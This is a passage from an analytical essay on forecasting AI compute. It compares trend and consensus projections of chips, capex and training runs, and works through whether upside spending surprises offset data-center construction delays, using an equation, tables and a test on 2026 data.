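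Dean projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, the product of 2.25 from growth in the world stock and 1.5 from the company's rising share of it. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which implies about 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI's conversion of OpenAI's disclosures gives 1.7 million, or 1.09 times the projection.

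Growth seems to have continued at about that pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Spending may not track computing power, though, especially in a year when chip rental prices rose.

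### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. It scores each quantitative prediction on "pace of progress", where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but compute growth was mostly on pace. Weighting each category equally gives an average of 58% to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the individual scores, and the grade for compute fits Epoch AI's estimates.

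They see the largest training run as a possible exception. They estimate that by early 2026 no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out. They stress that they are very unsure, because companies rarely disclose training compute. Grok 4 is the largest known run on Epoch AI's list, but a company could have done a larger one in secret.

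GPT-5 also broke an older trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each main GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. Another such increase would have meant about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but OpenAI didn't scale up that far. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI was unhappy with GPT-4.5 and thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

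OpenAI had plenty of chips, since its total computing power more than tripled during 2025, but it chose to use them for things other than a larger training run. A projection of the largest training run can therefore be too high even in a year when every hardware forecast is too low. Dean's forecast allowed for some of this by predicting that the leading company would move chips from pretraining to experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training.

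### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered the limits set by electric power, chip production, data and latency (the time signals take to pass between and through chips). It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chip production.

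The forecast of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by 2030 is about what companies will be able to do, so it could be right even if nobody attempts such a run. Growth so far is consistent with it. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030 implies about 4 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025, and reaching it at the end of 2030 implies 1 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's training compute was 1.3 times the first figure and 5 times the second.

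In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached much the same conclusion as before, that growth in compute, investment and energy use could continue to 2030. It says the most credible reasons for a break in the trend are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI. This adds little independent evidence, because Epoch AI was reviewing its own projection and most of the period was still ahead.

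The remaining growth will be harder to achieve. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, so compute would have to grow 3.0 times a year until the end of 2030. The number of chips per run and their speed have together grown 2.4 times a year. At that rate, if runs don't get any longer, the largest would reach only about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a third of that.

Developers could close the gap by taking a larger share of the world's chips. This is how OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than the world total, and Epoch AI expects that to continue in 2026. But within a few years, the leading companies may hold so much of the total that their compute can't grow much faster than chip production. Epoch AI doubts that production could speed up enough to compensate without dramatic economic changes, because AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a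 year.

A repost of Epoch AI's updates, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, includes a forecast that no data center will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which new sites should restore the growth trend. The size of the largest data center has been doubling every seven months, so extending that trend through a twelve-month lull would overestimate the largest site's size by a factor of 3.3 by the end of the lull.

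### Consensus and trend forecasts compared

Analysts and trend forecasters made very different predictions for 2025. In January, analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow by about 20%. In April, Dean expected worldwide spending on AI data centers to grow by 48%, from $270 billion to $400 billion. Hyperscaler capex actually grew by 73%, or to 1.44 times the analysts' forecast. If AI data center spending grew at the same rate, it was 1.17 times Dean's forecast. Dean had three more months of news, and the two forecasts cover different kinds of spending, but most of the difference comes from the growth rates they assumed.

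The table collects the results for the compute projections, with analysts' forecasts in the last two rows for comparison.

| Forecast | Method | Quantity | Years ahead | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Assumed spending × price trend | Largest training run in 2025 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Cotra and Davidson, as scored by Crox | Yearly growth rates | Growth in training compute | 5 | 3.7 |
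| The same, without longer runs | Yearly growth rates | Growth in the speed of the computers used | 5 | About 0.5 |
| Dean, 2025 | Supply chain | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Dean, 2025 | Supply chain | H100e operating at the end of 2025 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Analysts, January 2025 | Consensus | Hyperscaler capex in 2025 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Analysts, January 2023 | Consensus | Nvidia's revenue in the July 2024 quarter | 1.5 | 3.4 |

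Compute projections were too low on several measures, but they missed by much less per year than the consensus did. Even the factor of 3.7 for Cotra and Davidson is equivalent to a factor of 1.3 a year, and it reflects longer training runs rather than unexpected chip supply. Dean's ratios are small partly because the forecast looked only eight months ahead.

Trend forecasts also err in both directions. A forecast that extended Epoch AI's growth rate for chip sales, 3.3 times a year, from 2024 was 74% too high after two years. Unlike the analysts, trend forecasters don't assume that growth will fade, so their forecasts are too low when growth speeds up and too high when it slows.

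Correcting a trend forecast by the size of the analysts' error would therefore be a mistake. Capex beat the consensus by 44% that year. Raising Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e by the same percentage would have given 26 million, which is 28% more than chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 and about 60% more than were running.

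## Whether the surprises offset a slippage discount

Adjusting Dean's forecast only for delays would also have been a mistake. Ansar's figures imply an average delay of eight months on a two-year build. Taking eight months of growth off the 18 million H100e that Dean forecast for the end of 2025 leaves about 10.5 million, a third less than the roughly 16 million that were running. Applying both the 44% increase and the eight-month cut gives 15 million, which is close to the actual number and not far from Dean's original forecast.

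### Drop it, keep it or widen the range

One could conclude that the errors from upside surprises and delays roughly cancel, and that a forecaster should drop the slippage discount. Dean's published forecast came within about 12% of Epoch AI's figures for both chips sold and chips running. The errors may also cancel in future, because unexpected demand raises spending but also creates queues for transformers, turbines and electricians. Years with large surprises should therefore tend to be years with long delays. If so, correcting only for delays would make a fairly accurate forecast less accurate.

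The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about development projects in 1967. He wrote that planners underestimate the difficulties but also underestimate their own ability to solve them, so projects often turn out well anyway. He called this the Hiding Hand and based it on 11 projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) tested it on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, comparing construction costs and first-year benefits with the original estimates, and found that the Hiding Hand was rare. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) reports that it occurs in one project in five.

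Lavagnon Ika, a critic of that work, got the opposite result by asking World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects they remembered. In Ika's data the Hiding Hand was four times as common as the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg objects that supervisors remember their projects too fondly, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success, so random answers would make 57% of projects successful. Flyvbjerg's measured costs and benefits are the better evidence, and given them we shouldn't presume that upside surprises offset a slippage discount. But his data cover single projects, while the AI surprises came from the spending of a whole industry, so the surprises could still offset the discount here.

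The opposite view is that the discount should stay because the errors concern different quantities. Analysts misjudged how much Meta would decide to spend, while developers misjudge how long a building will take. Learning that Meta will spend more is no reason to expect an electrical transformer to arrive sooner. Flyvbjerg's reference-class method also leads to keeping the discount for a single project, because it uses only the outcomes of similar projects.

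The 2025 data support keeping the discount. Axios reports that nearly 6 gigawatts of data centers came online worldwide that year, the most ever. Yet 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media (2026), which draws on the same Sightline Climate research. For 2026, developers planned at least 16 gigawatts, and Sightline expected 30% to 50% of large projects to be late. If half the planned capacity slipped, the remaining 8 gigawatts would still exceed the 2025 total by about a third, so capacity can grow rapidly even when many projects are late.

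A third possibility is that both errors are real but too uncertain to correct, so a forecaster should widen the range and leave its center alone. Suppose spending could be anywhere from the forecast amount to 50% above it, and the delay anywhere from zero to eight months. If new capacity grows 2.5 times a year, the outcome could range from 54% to 150% of the projection. The geometric midpoint of that range is 90%, and moving the center by 10% hardly matters when the range is so wide.

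That argument works only if the two errors are similar in size. If the typical delay is six months and the typical spending surprise is zero, the center of the projection is too high by more than half, and widening the range doesn't correct it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also reject a blanket discount, but their reason is that a good site-by-site forecast already uses realistic dates, not that the errors cancel out.

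### An equation for new capacity

Which answer is right depends on the sizes of the errors. For the computing capacity added in a given period, they combine like this:

actual ÷ projected new capacity = (*S* ÷ *C*) × *G*^(−*d*)

*S* is actual spending divided by projected spending. *C* is the actual cost of a unit of computing power divided by the cost the projection assumed. *G* is the yearly growth factor of new capacity, and *d* is the delay in years.

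The last term is the slippage discount, written with a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time. At growth of 2.5 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate since 2024, a six-month delay alone leaves 2.5^(−0.5), or 63%, of the projected amount.

Setting the result to 1 gives the break-even delay, the longest delay that a spending surprise can make up for:

*d* = ln(*S* ÷ *C*) ÷ ln *G*

A 25% surprise, the minimum for hyperscaler capex in 2024 and 2025, offsets 0.223 ÷ 0.916 = 0.24 years of slippage, or 2.9 months. If computing power also costs 10% more than the projection assumed, the offset falls to 1.7 months. The table repeats the calculation for the larger estimate of the 2025 surprise, 44%, and for 2026. All rows use growth of 2.5 times a year.

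| Spending ratio *S* | Cost ratio *C* | Break-even delay | New capacity after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 63% |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.9 months | 79% |
| 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.7 months | 72% |
| 1.44 | 1.00 | 4.8 months | 91% |
| 1.44 | 1.10 | 3.5 months | 83% |
| 1.50 (2026) | 1.18 | 3.1 months | 80% |

The cost ratio in the last row comes from a rough estimate that higher memory prices account for $118 billion of the $790 billion expected for 2026.

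None of these surprises is large enough to offset a six-month delay. That would take 58% more spending than projected, and offsetting Ansar's eight months would take 84% more. Offsetting a three-month delay takes only 26% more, so the surprises of 2024 and 2025 were about large enough to offset the shorter delays that satellite analysts have reported, but not the longer ones.

The result depends on how fast capacity grows. If new capacity grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a 25% upside surprise would offset 6.6 months of delay. A delay reduces compute most when growth is fastest, so a forecaster who expects growth to slow should use a smaller discount for the same delay.

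The spending ratio should cover computing equipment, and total capex is an imperfect stand-in because it also includes buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers, according to Fitzgerald. An unexpected increase in capex that went entirely to buildings would add no chips that year.

A slippage discount should count only the delay that the projection left out. If a forecast already assumes three months to install chips, it needs a correction only for installation time beyond that.

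Delays can also reduce spending. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October 2026 came from late deliveries of outside capacity, so the company's spending ratio already reflects part of the delay. Applying the full delay term would count that part twice. The cut was only about 3% of Microsoft's planned spending, but the overlap would grow if delays became more common.

### One data center, the world total and the largest training run

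A slippage discount applies best to the opening date of a single data center. Spending elsewhere in the industry doesn't help finish that building, so *S* drops out and only the delay is left. DataOne promised 25 megawatts by July 2025 and 50 by September at the New Jersey site it was building for Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 25 arrived around October and the full 50 in January or February 2026. The site ran late even though Nvidia beat its guidance throughout that period.

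The size of the discount should depend on the developer and the stage of the project. Latitude Media reports that delays are worst among smaller and newer companies. Oracle told investors to expect delivery of a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the campus to have no power before 2029 because the gas pipeline lacks approval. An eight-month discount would be far too small for that campus and too large for a nearly finished building with its equipment on site.

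Even the rate of lateness is unclear, since Sightline's 26% is far below Ansar's nine in ten. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "late". Sightline's late projects slipped into the next year, so its figure may not count a site due in March that opened in November, while Ansar's presumably would.

Delays affect the record for the largest site less than they affect any single site, because several companies are competing for the record. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 list, Google's Goodnight site is due to take the record in October 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids is due to expand past it six weeks later, and Meta's Hyperion is due to pass both on 1 January 2028. If Goodnight slipped by a year and the others kept to their dates, Hyperion would still hold the record at the start of 2028.

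Construction delays and unexpectedly high spending both affect the world's total compute. A late building reduces the total only when powered space is short everywhere, while unexpected spending adds chips wherever they end up.

A surprise in one year's additions raises the total stock by a smaller percentage. Buyers added about 13.3 million H100e in 2025 to a stock of 6.7 million. If a forecaster had expected 10.6 million, additions would have been 25% above the forecast, but the year-end stock would have been only 15% above it. In Epoch AI's reference case, the one-quarter lag between sale and use takes 20% off the stock. If a projection treated every chip sold as running, a 25% surprise in one year's additions would therefore not offset even a one-quarter lag.

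Sightline's delay rates shouldn't be applied directly to a world total either. Its data cover announced projects above 50 megawatts, and it found about 5 gigawatts under construction for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say satellite images show more than that at the two largest hyperscalers' own sites alone. If they are right, the projects Sightline misses are disproportionately the ones that open on time.

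The size of the largest training run depends less on either forecasting error than on how a company divides its compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Even $10 billion is under 2% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because a run uses chips for a few months while the hyperscalers are buying whole data centers, but it shows that the industry's total funding does not limit a single run. OpenAI's choice not to scale up GPT-5's pretraining mattered more to the size of the largest run in 2025 than any delay did.

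A leading company can also outgrow the world total for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and their combined holdings grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If world compute triples every year, one year of such gains offsets a delay of about three months.

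A delay does matter if the run needs new capacity at one particular site. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that, on current trends, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e. According to the dates Epoch gave in June 2026, no site would be that large until mid-November 2027, when the one in Cedar Rapids would expand from about 1 million H100e to 3.5 million. A company would have to control that site and finish the expansion on time, unless it could spread the run over several sites.

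| Target | Effect of a spending surprise | Effect of a delay | Other main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date of one data center | Almost none | Full | Permits, and the developer's experience |
| World's operating compute | Full for new capacity, smaller for the stock | Partial, because chips can go to other sites | Cost of computing power |
| Largest training run | Indirect | Large if the run needs one particular site, otherwise small | How the company divides its compute |

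A forecaster should keep the slippage discount for single sites, and calculate both the discount and the upward correction for surprises for the world total. The case for a wider range is strongest for the largest training run, because the biggest unknown there is a decision that forecasters can't predict from construction records or Nvidia's revenue.

### Surprises that the trend already contains

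Epoch AI measured growth of 2.5 times a year over a period in which spending kept beating forecasts, and those surprises helped produce that rate. Applying it to the 13.3 million H100e sold in 2025 gives 33 million for 2026. Adding 25% for a spending surprise would give 42 million, or 3.1 times the 2025 figure. That would be right only if spending beat forecasts by even more than it did during the period Epoch AI measured.

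Epoch AI's finding that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months is based on observed capacity, so it already reflects the usual delays. A projection that extends this trend should be discounted only for any increase in those delays. Epoch AI also lists future opening dates, and a discount can apply to those if sites have tended to open later than listed.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, July 2026) reported that a firm called Currence expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. Its figures of 777 projects, 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 and 5 gigawatts under construction all match Sightline's from February. A forecaster who treats the report as a second study will be too confident about the delay rate. Because the figures are the same, it also can't show what happened between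 February and July.

### Demand that lengthens the queue

The equation treats spending and delay as separate terms, but high spending can cause delay. Large power transformers now take an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), which cites a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A data center building takes about two years to construct, so a developer who orders the transformer on the day construction starts will have a finished building about 24 weeks before the transformer arrives.

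Suppose factories can make 100 transformers a year and have orders for 200, so a new customer waits two years. If the order book grows by a quarter, to 250, the wait rises to two and a half years. The extra six months is about twice the 2.9 months that a 25% spending surprise can offset, so in this example the extra demand reduces new capacity below the original projection. The real effect should be smaller, because AI developers are only some of the customers and factories can expand. Developers also order earlier. The oil company Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their power.

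Spending surprises take time to cause delays. Sightline's Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before demand accelerated and before the current shortages of labor and equipment. Even so, a quarter of those projects were late, and Wang expects the 2026 projects to have a harder time. If she is right, the spending surprises of 2025 will cause more delays than those seen that year.

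Treating spending and delay as independent also makes the forecast range too wide. In the earlier example, the range was 54% to 150% because it allowed for high spending with no delay and for ordinary spending with an eight-month delay. If high spending always came with the long delay, and ordinary spending with none, the two outcomes would be 81% and 100%. Real cases will fall between these extremes. In a slump, spending falls and queues get shorter.

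Delays at different sites are also linked. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* notes that many AI companies share suppliers, who must decide for themselves how many factories to build. When one supplier falls behind, many sites are late together. Averaging over a hundred sites therefore removes much less uncertainty than it would if their delays were independent, so the range for the world total is wider.

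### Relying on a single boom

Every spending ratio in the table above comes from the same boom. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein criticise Hirschman for relying on a small set of projects, several of them picked because they had turned out well. A forecaster who derives a permanent correction factor from 2023 to 2025 makes the same mistake and assumes that spending will never fall short of forecasts.

Spending can also fall short of projections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if it doesn't produce enough revenue. If spending came in 30% below a projection and sites were three months late, new capacity would be 56% of the projected amount. A forecaster who had dropped the discount because of past surprises would have allowed for neither problem.

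The companies also have less of their own cash to fund another upside surprise in spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft over the twelve months to September 2026 was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. Another surprise is still possible, but the drop is a reason to center the spending ratio for future years closer to 1 than past ratios suggest.

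### A procedure, tried on 2026

A forecaster can put these corrections together in five steps:

1. Identify the baseline. Write down what it measures, for what date and who made it, and find out which delays it already includes.
2. Correct spending from the record of the same kind of forecast over the same horizon.
3. Correct the cost of computing power, using prices for the chips that buyers will actually get.
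4. Correct the delay from the record of similar sites and developers, leaving out any delay the baseline includes.
5. Set the range, allowing for the link between spending and delay, and compare the result with new data.

The second step requires care because forecasting records differ so much. Analysts' year-ahead capex forecasts were at least 25% too low, while Meta exceeded its own 2025 plan by 16%. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) describes an August 2023 forecast that the industry could package 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. By January 2025, another model projected that TSMC alone would exceed 80,000 a month by the end of that year, about three times as many. Both numbers are forecasts, so comparing them shows how much expectations rose but doesn't measure the first forecast's error. Still, a compute projection based on the 2023 packaging forecast would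 have needed a much larger correction than one based on capex.

The third step requires the cost of computing power, not just the price of a chip, because a chip that costs three times as much and computes four times as fast still makes computing power cheaper. Bajarin expects the average price of semiconductors of all kinds to rise by nearly 185% between 2025 and 2028 while unit sales grow only 25% to 30%, but this doesn't give the cost of computing power. Dean's assumptions are more useful because they include the total cost of owning one H100e, which falls from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026. If it stayed at $25,000, the cost ratio would be 1.25, which would offset all of a 25% spending surprise.

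Data for 2026 allow a first test of the procedure on three hypothetical projections of the H100e that buyers would add that year, all starting from the 13.3 million added in 2025. The first uses analysts' capex consensus from December 2025, $527 billion, which was 30% above Visible Alpha's figure for 2025. If computing power per dollar also rose by 30%, about the historical rate, additions would be 1.69 times the 2025 figure. The second uses the growth rate that Epoch AI published in January 2026, 3.3 times a year. The third uses Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.5 times a year, which nobody had at the time.

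Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds for the whole of 2026, buyers will add 32 million H100e, raising the stock of chips from 20 million to 52 million.

| Baseline | Projected additions (million H100e) | Outcome ÷ projection | With a three-month delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' capex consensus | 22.5 | 1.42 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
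| Growth of 2.5 times | 33 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Growth of 3.3 times | 44 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

A forecaster who started from the consensus could have dropped the discount for any delay of up to about four and a half months. One who started from either growth rate needed the whole discount, because no upside surprise offset the delay. A forecaster who used the 3.3 growth rate also needed a further cut, because growth had already slowed.

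The consensus row also provides a check on costs. According to Software Strategies Blog, Goldman Sachs's count of the 2026 consensus had risen to about $800 billion by August, 1.52 times its December figure. Dividing 1.52 by 1.42 gives a cost ratio of 1.07. That is lower than the 1.18 implied by higher memory prices, so better chips may have offset part of the increase, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

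The 32 million could still turn out too low. By Epoch AI's estimate, shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters to about 2 million H100e, while growth of 2.5 times a year is 26% a quarter. One supplier's jump doesn't change the world total by much, but the next update should include it.

Delays are harder to test because they require checking sites one at a time. Epoch AI's June 2026 list gives dates in the second half of the year for new capacity at 17 sites, including about a million H100e each at Abilene, Cedar Rapids and Meta's Prometheus. The new capacity was due by mid-November at 12 sites and is due in December at the other five. Comparing these dates with later satellite images would give a full distribution of delays, whereas Ansar gives only an average. It would also show whether sites are smaller than expected. In November 2025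 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, but the June list has 1.1 million for July and no later expansion. A discount based on this comparison would apply to Epoch AI's dates, and developers' own promises would probably need a larger one.
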